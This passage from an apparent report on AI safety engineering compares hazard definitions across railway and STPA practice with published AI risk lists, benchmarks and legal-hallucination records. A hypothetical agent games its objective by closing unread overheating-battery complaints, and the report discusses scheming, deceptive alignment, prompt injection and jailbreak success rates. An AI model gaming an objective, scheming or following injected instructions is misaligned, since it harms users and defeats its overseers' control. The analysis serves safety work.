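Railway suppliers have a milder version of the same problem, because they often develop a signalling product before they know which railway will buy it. Under EN 50129, the supplier makes assumptions about the product's setting, its connections to other equipment and the related hazards. Any assumptions that the buyer's procedures don't cover become conditions that anyone who installs the product must meet. The supplier may get safety approval for the generic product before any risk analysis is available, but whoever deploys it on a particular line must then ensure that it meets that line's tolerable hazard rates.

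The European Train Control System (ETCS), which supervises the speed of trains, is an example of a system whose hazard is defined at the supplier's own boundary. In its safety requirements, the EEIG ERTMS Users Group (2022) defines the "core hazard" as exceeding the safe speed or distance "as advised to ETCS". This wording leaves out errors in the information ETCS is given. If somebody gives ETCS a speed limit that is too high and the train obeys it, the train may derail without the core hazard occurring, because the wrong limit is a problem for whoever supplied it.

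A model developer could write something similar. For a language model that operates other software, one hazard might be "model issues a command that the deploying company has forbidden". This is a state at the model's own boundary that can lead to a loss in a bad enough setting, and the developer can work to prevent it. Its causes might include training that rewarded the model for finishing tasks by any means, or an instruction hidden in a web page. The developer could also attach conditions, such as requiring the deploying company to specify which commands are forbidden and to have a person approve any irreversible command.

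So the objection is too strong, but the railway answer removes only part of the difficulty. A signalling supplier knows that its product will control trains, whereas a developer of a general model can't foresee most of the losses, so many links from hazards to losses will stay blank or rest on guesses. Khlaaf proposes borrowing from automated driving the "operational design domain", a description of the specific conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. This would give the developer something definite to analyse, although customers may still use the model outside those conditions.

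Railways also have a "duty holder", a body with overall accountability for operating the system. If a supplier finds a new hazard that isn't connected to any known one, EN 50129 requires the supplier to tell the duty holder what it has learned about the causes, consequences and risk. The duty holder then decides whether the hazard is relevant, and if it is, the two must agree on how to reduce the risk. When somebody downloads a model and builds a product alone, there may be no one in this role, and the model's developer may never hear about the product.

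Many developers also run their own chatbots. They choose the filters, write the instructions and can see how people use the product, so they can't claim not to know the setting in which it is used.

### Errors under every definition

Whether biased training data is a hazard depends on the definition of hazard and on where the system boundary is drawn. Calling it a hazard would be a mistake in an STPA analysis of a car, but it is correct under Schnitzer and colleagues' definition, and it can be correct for a company whose product is the dataset. Anyone who calls an entry mislabeled should therefore be able to name the definition and boundary they are using.

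Some entries are wrong whichever standard and system boundary the analyst uses. The clearest example is listing the harm itself as a hazard. "Pedestrian is killed" is a loss in STPA, harm in Guide 51 and ISO 12100, and a consequence in bow-tie analysis. The military and railway standards treat it as the result of a mishap or an accident. None of them classes it as a hazard, and moving the boundary doesn't change that, because all three companies in the car example are trying to prevent the death.

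Lost equipment or service is harder to classify. A power cut is a loss for the electricity company, but a hospital could reasonably record it as a hazard under a broad definition. In EN 50129, an accident can be the loss of a system or service, but the equivalent international definition uses "harm", which doesn't include such losses.

A risk rating, such as "high probability of a collision", also does not belong in a hazard list, because a rating needs a separate hazard to apply to.

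Changing the definition of a hazard also can't fix vague entries. "Unsafe AI behaviour" would be useless to a carmaker, an airline or a railway, whichever definition they use. EN 50129 warns that methods which produce large numbers of trivial or imprecise hazards often waste resources and can mislead. It treats a list that runs into the hundreds as a sign of a poor study, except for very large undertakings.

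Finally, a company shouldn't mix definitions in one list without saying so. It could follow ICAO and record darkness, rain and missed pedestrians as hazards, or follow STPA and record only the car's failure to keep a safe distance. If it puts all four in one column, a reader can't tell whether they are four separate dangers or one danger and three of its causes.

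## What published AI lists contain

Anyone starting a hazard log for an AI product will probably borrow entries from the many published lists. The titles of these lists are unreliable because, as Khlaaf complains, AI writers treat "hazard", "risk" and "threat" as the same word, and they do this in headings too. The only way to find out what a list contains is to read every entry.

That needs a sorting rule. Take the system to be the whole product as its operator runs it, with the model, filters, instructions and interface inside the boundary. Each entry then gets one of seven labels:

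- Loss: somebody is harmed, or something people value is damaged or gone.
- System-level hazard: a state or output of the whole product that its designers can prevent and that leads to a loss in some worst-case environment.
- Failure mode: the model or another component does its job wrongly in a particular way.
- Attack: somebody deliberately interferes with the system.
- Environmental change: the world outside the system no longer matches what the designers prepared for.
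- Capability: something the model is able to do, whether or not it ever does it.
- Cause: anything else that helps bring about a hazard, such as a design decision.

In STPA, attacks and failure modes are also causes. They have separate labels here because they need different remedies. For example, better training data may fix a failure mode but won't stop a determined attacker.

The lists don't contain these labels, so the classifications below are this report's own judgements. Question marks show where another reader could reasonably choose a different label.

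### Twenty-four root causes

Schnitzer and colleagues, at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, collected 24 "AI hazards" from the literature. They use the term for root causes, so it is unsurprising that the list is full of causes.

| No. | Entry | What it means | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inadequate specification of the operational design domain | Nobody has properly described the conditions the product must work in | Cause |
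| 2 | Inappropriate degree of automation | The product does too much without a person | Cause |
| 3 | Inadequate planning of performance requirements | Developers measure something that doesn't reflect the product's purpose | Cause |
| 4 | Insufficient development documentation | Developers didn't record their decisions | Cause |
| 5 | Inappropriate transparency to end users | Users know too little to operate the product properly | Cause |
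| 6 | Missing hardware requirements | Nobody worked out how much computing power the product needs | Cause |
| 7 | Untrustworthy data source | Developers rely on data of doubtful origin | Cause |
| 8 | Lack of data understanding | Developers misread their own data | Cause |
| 9 | Discriminative data bias | The data misrepresents some groups of people | Cause |
| 10 | Harming users' data privacy | The data includes personal information | Loss? |
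| 11 | Incorrect data labels | The model learns from wrong answers | Cause |
| 12 | Data poisoning | Somebody plants malicious data in the training set | Attack |
| 13 | Insufficient data representation | The data has too few examples, especially of rare situations | Cause |
| 14 | Problems of synthetic data | Simulated data differs from real data | Cause |
| 15 | Inappropriate data splitting | Developers train on data they should have kept for the final test | Cause |
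| 16 | Poor model design choices | Developers pick an unsuitable model | Cause |
| 17 | Over- and underfitting | The model follows its training data too closely or too loosely | Cause |
| 18 | Lack of explainability | Developers can't see why the model gives its answers | Cause |
| 19 | Unreliability in corner cases | The model goes wrong on rare or ambiguous inputs | Failure mode |
| 20 | Lack of robustness | A small change in the input changes the output a lot | Failure mode? |
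| 21 | Uncertainty concerns | The model gives no confidence level, or a wrong one | Cause? |
| 22 | Operational data issues | Real data turns out to differ from the test data | Environmental change? |
| 23 | Data drift | Inputs move away from the training data over time | Environmental change |
| 24 | Concept drift | The relationship between inputs and outputs changes | Environmental change |

That makes 17 causes, three environmental changes, two failure modes, one attack and one loss. There is no system-level hazard.

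Some of these entries could be classified differently. Entry 21 covers both models that give no confidence level, which is a design gap and therefore a cause, and models that report 99% confidence in a wrong answer, which is a failure mode. Entry 22 might describe a poor test set rather than a change in the world. The title of entry 10 names a loss, but its description is mostly about the presence of personal data, so the list may not contain a loss either.

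None of these changes would add a hazard for the whole product. A company that sold only the model could treat "unreliability in corner cases" as a hazard at its own boundary, much as the perception supplier did with the missed pedestrian, but it would first have to specify which cases it meant and which wrong outputs mattered.

### A ground fault that nobody reports

Schnitzer and colleagues tried their method on a power-grid product that uses a neural network to detect high-impedance ground faults, in which a small current leaks from a power line into the ground. Such faults can start wildfires, and even specialists find them hard to spot. The network checks for faults using measurements of voltage and current over time. If it finds one, it alerts a person, who decides what to do.

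They simulated the process by interviewing the lead data scientist, who was also the domain expert, for four hours over three sessions. The paper follows four entries:

- Discriminative data bias: they ruled it out, because the data consists only of voltages and currents.
- Lack of robustness: they thought an attack on the input data extremely unlikely, but measurements can be noisy. Developers should therefore test the network on artificially disturbed data, set a maximum tolerable drop in performance, and retrain if the drop is larger.
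- Transparency to end users: a dashboard shows the operator which input data led to an alert.
- Data drift: a grid in another climate may produce different readings, so developers should retrain the network for new locations and regularly check whether the data has shifted.

These are sensible precautions, but the state that endangers people, in which a ground fault persists and the operator is not alerted, never becomes an entry. The identification step couldn't have produced it, because that step only filters the list of 24, which doesn't include that state.

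The omission matters when someone sets the maximum tolerable drop in performance. In an invented example, a detector checks 1,000 readings, ten of which show a fault. One version misses five of the faults and gets everything else right. Another catches all ten but raises five false alarms. Both are right 99.5% of the time, but the first leaves five undetected faults on the grid, while the second sends an operator to check five healthy lines. An engineer who had written down the hazard would set a separate limit for missed faults, and would probably add a second hazard, in which the operator shuts down a healthy grid because of a false alarm.

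Schnitzer and colleagues point out that some errors matter more than others. For example, a missed diagnosis can be worse than a misjudged job application. They want domain experts to help set the limits, but their process has no step for recording the hazard, so the experts have to remember it.

Starting from the hazard would also reveal causes outside the neural network. The alert might appear on a screen nobody is watching, or the operator might have stopped trusting alerts after a week of false ones. The entry on transparency could lead a thoughtful team to consider the operator's distrust, but probably not the unwatched screen.

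The paper offers an initial list for developers, based on one industrial product and mainly about neural networks. For a data scientist deciding what to check before training a model, the list is more useful than a statement like "a ground fault persists", but it is wrong to call its entries hazards.

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) reuses the list but calls its entries "AI safety concerns". It takes the term and its definition from earlier work, and notes that the 2023 paper called the same things AI hazards. It defines a concern as an AI-specific underlying issue that may negatively affect the safety of a system. A concern can lead to a "hazardous situation", so the two terms now have different meanings. This also suits the paper's example, a driverless regional train, because railway engineers already have their own definition of a hazard.

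The later method is better at turning a cause into something testable. "Lack of robustness" is too broad to measure, so the team breaks it down into conditions that matter for the product, such as fog and heavy rain for the train, and sets a pass-or-fail requirement for each. For "poor model design choices", the requirement might be that a set number of independent experts have reviewed and approved the reasons for each choice. Schnitzer and colleagues also warn, in the 2024 paper, that a good score for one component may be weak evidence that the whole train is safe. They want safety, AI and railway specialists to judge the train's overall safety together.

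### Chatbot responses named after crimes

The industry group MLCommons runs a standard safety test for chatbots. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe its first full version, which has 12 "hazard categories". Half of the titles name crimes or other losses, but the definitions are about something else:

| Category | What the title names | A response breaks the rules if it ... |
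|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | Loss | enables, encourages or endorses violent crime |
| Nonviolent crimes | Loss | does the same for crimes such as fraud, theft or hacking |
| Sex-related crimes | Loss | does the same for crimes such as assault or trafficking |
| Child sexual exploitation | Loss | contains, describes, enables, encourages or endorses it |
| Suicide and self-harm | Loss | enables, encourages or endorses intentional self-harm |
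| Defamation | Loss | is false and likely to injure a living person's reputation |
| Indiscriminate weapons | Objects outside the system | enables, encourages or endorses making them |
| Intellectual property | Something people value | violates somebody's rights |
| Privacy | Something people value | reveals non-public information that could endanger someone's security |
| Hate | A kind of content | demeans people for sensitive personal characteristics |
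| Specialised advice | An ordinary use | gives medical, legal, financial or election advice without a disclaimer |
| Sexual content | An ordinary use in some products | contains pornography or erotic chat |

Inverting the first title gives "there must be no violent crimes", which no chatbot company can promise. Inverting the definition gives "the chatbot must not give responses that enable, encourage or endorse violent crime". A company can work towards that with training and filters, and test whether it has succeeded. Like the nuclear plant's release of radioactive material, such a response crosses the system boundary and may or may not hurt anyone.

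By their definitions, at least ten of the 12 categories are system-level hazards. Intellectual property is doubtful because a response that violates somebody's rights has arguably caused the loss already. Specialised advice is doubtful because MLCommons instructs its annotators, the people who judge responses, to check whether such advice carries a disclaimer and to ignore whether it is correct. A chatbot that recommends ten times the right dose of a drug therefore passes if it adds "consult a doctor", while one that states when and where to vote without a disclaimer fails. The dangerous state is that a user gets wrong advice and is likely to act on it, though a missing disclaimer can contribute to harm.

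Ghosh and colleagues treat sexual content much as Leveson and Thomas treated the reactor shutdown. Sexual content is a hazard in a product for children but perhaps a feature in one for adults, so companies can leave the category out when it doesn't apply.

The test's predecessor shows how easily "harm" and "hazard" can be confused. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) insist on separating a harm from its origin, which they call a hazard. Later, their criteria for choosing categories refer to "the harm that is caused by the models' response (i.e., the hazard)". This fits their definition if the bracket explains "response", but contradicts it if the bracket explains "harm". The criteria also select categories by the harm, for example by whether it is widely recognised as illegal, which may be why the category titles include crimes.

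The MLCommons taxonomy is meant to get many annotators to judge responses in the same way. They need only decide whether a response breaks any of the rules, not which one. MLCommons did not intend the taxonomy as an engineering hazard list, and Ghosh and colleagues state that it "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm".

The test's design has the same limit. The official version has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each category, all written to draw out bad responses from the chatbot. Some imitate a user who asks outright, and others imitate a user who offers a pretext, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Each conversation lasts one turn. The score measures how a chatbot responds to such requests, but not how often people make them or what they do with the answers, so a company that copies the test's definitions into its hazard log can't use the scores to fill in the likelihood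 column.

### A library of 1,725 risks

A group led from MIT maintains the largest collection, the AI Risk Repository. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. They wanted to clarify a vocabulary in which one word can cover several problems. "Privacy", for instance, may refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance.

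The AI Risk Repository sorts its entries in two ways. Its Causal Taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether they did so intentionally, and whether it happened before or after deployment. Its Domain Taxonomy has seven subject areas, divided into 24 subdomains.

The causal labels are less informative than they sound. "Human, unintentional, before deployment" fits a mislabelled photograph, a badly chosen objective and a forgotten hardware requirement equally well. This label narrows down who was involved and when, which may help a regulator, but an engineer still has to find out what went wrong.

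Slattery and colleagues label 62% of the risks in the 74 frameworks as arising after deployment and only 13% as arising before it. In the Siemens list, by contrast, 21 of the 24 entries can arise before anyone evaluates or deploys the system. The frameworks may neglect the development stage, a possibility Slattery and colleagues raise. Part of the gap may also come from the kinds of entries the lists contain, since causes tend to arise early and losses late.

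Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) criticise the Domain Taxonomy more directly. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, they argue that the two taxonomies don't cleanly separate cause from effect, because some of the domains are themselves causal factors, such as the seventh, "AI system safety, failures and limitations". They were criticising the 2024 version, but the taxonomy still includes that domain in 2026. Slattery and colleagues describe the Domain Taxonomy as capturing "consequent harms" in one place and as a catalogue of "hazards and harms" in another.

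Sorting the seventh domain's six subdomains supports the criticism:

| Subdomain | Type |
|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | Cause? |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | Capability |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Failure mode |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | Cause |
| AI welfare and rights | Loss, if AI systems can be harmed |
| Multi-agent risks | Cause |

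The first is doubtful because an AI system already acting against its operators' wishes could be in a hazardous state, depending on what it is doing. A system that only has the wrong goals is not yet in a hazardous state.

Other domains also include causes. "Socioeconomic and environmental harm" includes competition among AI developers and the failure of governments to keep up. Both may lead to unsafe products, but neither is a harm in itself. "Privacy and security" lists both leaked personal data and the software vulnerabilities through which it might leak.

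Some evidence suggests that the blurred categories cause trouble in use. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to assign the repository's entries to the seven domains, then compared the results with the repository's own labels. The two sets of labels matched 83% of the time. Many of the disagreements involved misuse, misinformation and the seventh domain. For example, one entry described someone using an ideal system for a purpose its makers never intended. The repository files this under system safety and failures, while GPT-4o labeled it malicious use. Rao and colleagues concluded that such cases were not necessarily errors, because the categories overlap.

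Slattery and colleagues say that the domains in their repository overlap, which is reasonable for a reference collection. They define risk very broadly, as the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence connected with AI. They suggest using the 24 subdomains as a checklist for design reviews, where an entry can remind a team of a problem to consider whether it is a cause, a failure mode, a hazard or a loss.

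They also recommend using the taxonomies to structure safety cases, where the overlap is a bigger problem. Weapons appear under malicious use, as something people do with AI, and again under dangerous capabilities, as something a model can help with. A developer who gave each subdomain its own branch would cover the same danger twice and might still never state what the product must not do.

### Does the order matter if the list is complete?

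Gipiškis and colleagues published a catalogue for standards committees to copy from freely. They call its entries "risk sources" and note that some standards use "hazard" for essentially the same concept. They have no strong opinion on which word is better.

They tried to fix the problem they had found in the repository by giving harms and sources of risk separate taxonomies. The taxonomy of harms is cleaner, but it still includes "automated decision-making" and "sexual content". Automated decisions, such as those used to approve loans and route ambulances, usually hurt no one. Most of the categories come from two earlier lists, one of them by NIST, the US standards agency, so the mixture may be partly inherited.

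How they sort sources is more useful, particularly the distinction between isolated failures and system failures. In an isolated failure, the harm matches the fault, as when a model that produces falsehoods misinforms people. In a system failure, the harm comes from how the parts interact. Their example is the stock market crash of May 2010, which happened partly because trading algorithms reacted to one another while each worked as intended. A list of failure modes would have missed it, as it would have missed the loss of the Mars Polar Lander.

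They also admit that the line between a capability and a failure can be hard to draw. A model's tendency to make things up, for example, is useful for writing fiction but a failure when the user wants facts. This is a good reason to describe the product's output and its setting before choosing a label.

Gipiškis and colleagues conclude that there is no obviously best way to organise a list of risk sources, and that completeness matters more than organisation. That is fair for a catalogue meant to keep people from overlooking things, but it is hard to tell whether a mixed list is complete. The Siemens list covers data problems thoroughly, so a reviewer could easily be reassured and not notice that it omits the missed ground fault. If the list had a separate column for hazards, the reviewer would easily see that the column was empty.

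Khlaaf raises a related objection to attempts to collect every possible hazard and harm of machine-learning models. Such collections don't show how a harm applies to a particular system, how likely it is or how to look for it. Better labels would help only with looking for a harm, and only somewhat. Working out how the harm applies and how likely it is requires an actual product.

### When a wrong objective becomes hazardous

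Safety specialists also write mixed lists. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI researchers for borrowing the term "safety case" without the methods behind it, but in their own sketch they treat weapons capabilities and deceptive alignment as hazardous events.

Neither the ability to explain how to make a nerve agent nor deceptive alignment is obviously an event. A model with that ability has it whatever task it is doing, so it is a capability in the scheme used here. The matching hazard would be something like "the system gives an unauthorised person substantial help with making a weapon". Deceptive alignment is a lasting condition of the model and therefore a cause. The hazard would be that the model takes forbidden actions and its operators can't detect or stop them.

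The choice affects which controls people think of. Feakins and colleagues trace the weapons capability to the training data, which is too large to clean completely. They then suggest training the model on human feedback, which is imperfect, and adding "deliberative alignment", which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. All of these steps change the model, whereas somebody who started from "gives an unauthorised person substantial help" would also ask who can get an account, whether anyone monitors the conversations, and what happens if a thief copies the model. Feakins and colleagues do mention restricting access elsewhere in the paper, and their safety case continues after deployment.

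Numbers are also harder to interpret when a list doesn't name the hazard. Research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, reported that deliberative alignment cut scheming (covertly pursuing other aims) from over 10% to under 1%. This is a large reduction in a cause, but how much safer it makes a product depends on what a scheming model could do in that product and whether somebody would notice.

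A good argument for listing capabilities anyway is that developers can test for them before release, whereas they may learn about a hazardous conversation only after it has happened. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models could help novices develop biological weapons. In this case, testing for a capability gave a useful warning before anyone had misused the models.

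The same labels help with questions about goal misspecification. Feakins and colleagues ask how much damage a wrong objective must threaten before it counts as hazardous, who decides, and whether the system has to be superintelligent and scheming. These questions come from treating misspecification as a cause, a hazard and a loss at different times, and they mostly go away once the cause, the hazard and the loss have separate entries.

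Suppose a manufacturer gives an AI agent the objective of keeping the number of open customer complaints low, when the company really wants the complaints dealt with. The wrong objective is a cause from the first day. As long as the agent only drafts replies for staff to check, there may be no hazard. Then the company lets it close complaints by itself, and it begins closing unread reports of overheating batteries. The product is now in a hazardous state, "safety complaints closed without human review", even if no battery has caught fire. A fire that injures somebody would be the loss.

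The amount of damage affects which losses the safety case covers, but it never turns the wrong objective into a hazard. A developer concerned only with catastrophes can set the threshold at thousands of deaths, which excludes the battery complaints from that safety case, though they will still be a hazard for the manufacturer. The system doesn't need to be superintelligent, since a simple script with the same objective and permissions could do the same thing.

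The answer is similar under Guide 51, though the wording differs. The wrong objective is a hazard from the start, and the hazardous event occurs when the agent closes a report that somebody needed to read. Stakeholders choose the losses, and engineers work out which states could lead to them. For frontier models, the choice of losses is still unsettled because it is unclear who the stakeholders are and who speaks for them.

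### One word, several meanings

The lists have little vocabulary in common. The table also includes the definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, as Ghosh and colleagues give it.

| Source | Word for an entry | Meaning | What the entries mostly are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnitzer and colleagues, 2023 | AI hazard | Underlying cause of a system not maintaining its intended functionality | Causes |
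| Schnitzer and colleagues, 2024 | AI safety concern | AI-specific underlying issue that may reduce safety | Causes |
| OECD | Hazard | Potential source of harm | No list, but MLCommons adopts the definition |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Hazard category | Kind of unacceptable response | Hazards, often with the titles of losses |
| Slattery and colleagues | Risk | Possibility of an unfortunate occurrence connected with AI | All types |
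| Gipiškis and colleagues | Risk source | Element that can give rise to risk | Mostly causes, attacks and failure modes |
| Feakins and colleagues | Hazardous event | Event that can cause harm | A capability and a cause |
| Bengio and colleagues | Risk | Malicious use, malfunction or systemic risk | Mostly losses |

Bengio and colleagues write for policymakers and divide risks by how they arise. Their chapters cover criminal activity, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, jobs and human autonomy. Unreliability is a failure mode, and loss of control is arguably a hazard. Most of the others are losses, which makes sense because policymakers have to decide what a country should worry about, not how to design AI systems.

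Papers that draw on the same source can still use terms differently. Rao and colleagues also follow the OECD, but they say a risk becomes a harm once it has done damage. On that reading, "risk" and "harm" refer to earlier and later stages of the same thing, and there is no separate word for the state in between.

### What developers list and what happens

Rao and colleagues compared the problems AI developers anticipate with those the press has reported. To find what developers anticipate, they collected about 460,000 model cards (the information pages that accompany AI models) from the sharing site Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections said nothing of substance, mostly because the developer had left the template's default text in place. The rest contained 37,401 mentions of risks, many copied from other cards.

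For the other side they used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports, which covered 869 incidents by January 2025. They had GPT-4o sort both into the seven MIT domains:

| Domain | Share of developers' risks | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 27% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
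| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 2% |

Malicious use stands out because its share of incidents is more than five times its share of the developers' risks. Most of those incidents were fraud, scams and manipulation. Rao and colleagues call this a blind spot, and they are probably right that many developers don't think hard about criminals.

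However, some of the difference may come from comparing different types of entry. Model cards list causes and failure modes, such as "misclassification due to tokenization" (tokenization splits text into pieces before a model reads it). Journalists write about losses, such as the injuries to warehouse workers when a robot burst a can of bear spray. A developer who writes that a voice generator sounds very natural is describing a capability that a telephone scam could use. Whether that entry counts as malicious use or as a technical property depends on whether the developer also describes the scam.

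The figures have other weaknesses. The developers' shares include copied text, so one popular model's card can count many times. The incidents are only those that reached the news, which, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, is more likely to cover a sudden fraud than a slow loss of jobs. GPT-4o's labels matched human labels for only 84% of a sample of 50 risks. None of this is likely to explain a fivefold gap by itself, but it makes its exact size uncertain.

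Model card writers also have an excuse, because they are describing a model and not a product. Someone who uploads an image generator can't know whether the next user will make film posters or fake passports. Even so, many entries are too vague for anyone to use. Rao and colleagues found the entries "makes mistakes" and "generates confusion", along with warnings against relying on a model for legal or medical advice. Such a warning is closer to a safety constraint than to a risk, and it leaves out the hazard behind it.

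One card for a text-to-video model lists a capability, "outputs realistic faces", as a risk. The incident database records a loss, a fraud in which scammers used fake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. Rao and colleagues point out that the capability is so broad that it could lead to many different harms. They want every risk entry to specify at least the situation in which harm might occur. For the video model, that could be "the product makes a convincing video of a real person without that person's consent". A developer could write a requirement to prevent that situation, test it, and link it to both the realistic faces and the fraud.

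## Jailbreak, hallucination and bioweapon attack as test cases

The mixed chatbot list put "jailbreak", "hallucination" and "bioweapon attack" next to each other, as if they were three dangers of the same kind. With the whole product inside the system boundary, each has a different type in STPA, and each stands in for a hazard that the list should have named:

| Entry | Type | Hazard it was standing in for | Possible loss |
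|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Cause (an attack) | Chatbot gives a user content that enables a serious crime | Somebody commits the crime |
| Hallucination | Failure mode | Legal research tool presents a false authority as genuine | Client loses the case, court punishes the lawyer |
| Bioweapon attack | Loss | System gives an unauthorised person substantial help with making a biological weapon | The attack itself |

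If these types are right, some jailbreaks should fail, some harmful answers should occur without a jailbreak, and many false statements should hurt nobody.

### Harmful answers with and without a jailbreak

In a typical jailbreak, someone gets past a chatbot's safeguards to obtain instructions it should refuse to give, then uses them to commit a crime. The jailbreak is the cause, the forbidden answer reaching the user is the hazard, and the crime is the loss.

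MLCommons has measured how much difference the attack makes. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, took 1,200 prompts from the group's chatbot test and gave them to 39 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They then gave the same models attack versions of the same prompts. A language model judged all the answers. These are the shares it flagged as breaking the rules, for six of the 12 categories:

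| Category | No attack | Attack | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11% | 37% | 26 |
| Specialised advice | 15% | 35% | 20 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 20% | 44% | 24 |
| Violent crimes | 25% | 44% | 19 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 26% | 41% | 15 |
| Sexual content | 41% | 47% | 6 |
| All 12 categories | 20% | 40% | 20 |

Taken at face value, the models broke the rules in a fifth of their answers when nobody attacked them. But the judge made many mistakes. In a check on attack prompts, it flagged 29.7% of acceptable answers and missed 17.1% of the bad ones. If *p* is the true share of bad answers, the share it flags should be

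0.829*p* + 0.297(1 − *p*).

Correcting for the judge's published error rates gives a true share of unacceptable answers of about 19% for the attack prompts, where the judge flagged about 40%. The correction doesn't work for the plain prompts, because a judge with these error rates would flag 29.7% of answers even if all of them were acceptable, and this one flagged only 20%. The judge presumably makes fewer mistakes on plain prompts, but the published error rates don't show how many of those flags were correct. Goel and colleagues say the judge is less accurate than they would accept in a finished version of the benchmark.

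*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It tested 31 models from 11 developers on harmful requests from the same MLCommons test. Three language models judged each answer by majority vote, and people reviewed the unclear cases. Direct requests produced unsafe answers 3.84% of the time, compared with about 55% for attacks. So an attack isn't necessary for a harmful answer, although it makes one far more likely.

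Whether jailbreaks now account for nearly all of the danger from the best models depends on what share of harmful requests are jailbreak attempts. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 harmful requests, of which 100 are jailbreak attempts. At the rates that Galisai and colleagues found, it would give about 380 unsafe answers to the plain requests and 55 to the jailbreak attempts. If half of the requests were jailbreak attempts, the figures would be about 190 and 2,760. Neither benchmark measures this share, so a company would have to find it in its own logs.

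Attacks also often fail. About 60% of the answers to attack prompts in the MLCommons test passed, and in the Galisai study, 16.73% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's models, which were the most resistant. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research group FAR.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack its testers ran, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300. A company that counted every attempt as a hazard would log many cases in which the safeguards worked.

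The choice of entry also affects which number a team tries to improve. The main measure in the MLCommons jailbreak test is the "Resilience Gap", the difference between a model's scores with and without attack. Sexual content has the smallest gap of the 12 categories, but also the highest share of flagged answers both with and without attack. For a children's product, this category would need the most work, because 41% of answers would still be flagged if every attack were stopped. A team with "jailbreak" on its hazard list might conclude from the gap that it needs the least.

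"There must be no jailbreaks" is also a poor requirement, because users write the prompts and the company can't stop them from trying to jailbreak the chatbot. Goel and colleagues quote a forthcoming update to ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard of AI terms, according to which jailbreaks "cannot be prevented entirely". The company can work towards "the chatbot must not give users content that enables a serious crime", for instance by checking answers before showing them, whatever the prompt looked like.

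That requirement also covers causes that the word "jailbreak" leaves out. Goel and colleagues use "jailbreak" only for input from a user, and use "prompt injection" for instructions that reach a model through a web page or document it reads. A team that listed only jailbreaks could overlook prompt injection. Starting from the forbidden output would give it a reason to look for other ways that output could arise.

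Jailbreaks still belong in the analysis, listed under the hazard alongside its other causes. A fourteenfold or even twofold increase in harmful answers is worth a security team's time, and the defences against attacks differ from those against ordinary mistakes.

### Invented court cases

A hallucination is a failure mode because the model was supposed to give true information and gave false information instead. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on what happens next, and examples involving lawyers are unusually well documented.

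Suppose a lawyer asks a model to draft a brief, and the draft cites a case that doesn't exist. The lawyer looks up the citation, finds nothing and deletes it. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool for looking up citations, run by the non-profit Free Law Project. The model has hallucinated, but the only loss is a few minutes of work.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, and in 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned them. The model's mistake was the same as in the draft, but here the lawyers presented the false cases to a court as real.

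Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such cases. It had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but according to Hicks, more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a case only if a court found or implied that somebody relied on hallucinated material, with some exceptions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It therefore leaves out hallucinations that somebody corrected in a draft and false citations that nobody noticed. The unnoticed ones may be the worst kind, because a judge could decide the case on one. Like the radioactive release that blows out to sea, an unnoticed false citation is a hazard that has occurred, and an organisation that records only sanctions will miss it.

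This limits what we can infer from the recent fall in cases. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 for the fourth with five weeks remaining. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools. That is plausible, but cases would also fall if lawyers checked their drafts more carefully, even with models hallucinating as often as before.

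Errors may also have become harder to spot. Hicks cites tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, or conceded points the client didn't need to give up. The cases cited in such a brief are real, so confirming that they exist won't reveal the problem.

To measure the failure mode itself, researchers have to test the tools' output before a lawyer edits it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which Varun Magesh and colleagues found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in research systems that retrieve legal sources before they answer. To calculate the number of bad filings from those rates, researchers would also need to know how many answers lawyers use and how many they check.

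### A false citation with no known cause

Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) describes a Nebraska Supreme Court ruling of 4 December 2026 on a criminal appeal brief that cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer admitted that the cases didn't exist and that she hadn't checked enough, but said she had not used generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court never established where the citations came from. It removed them and the arguments attached to them, referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel, and repeated that lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI.

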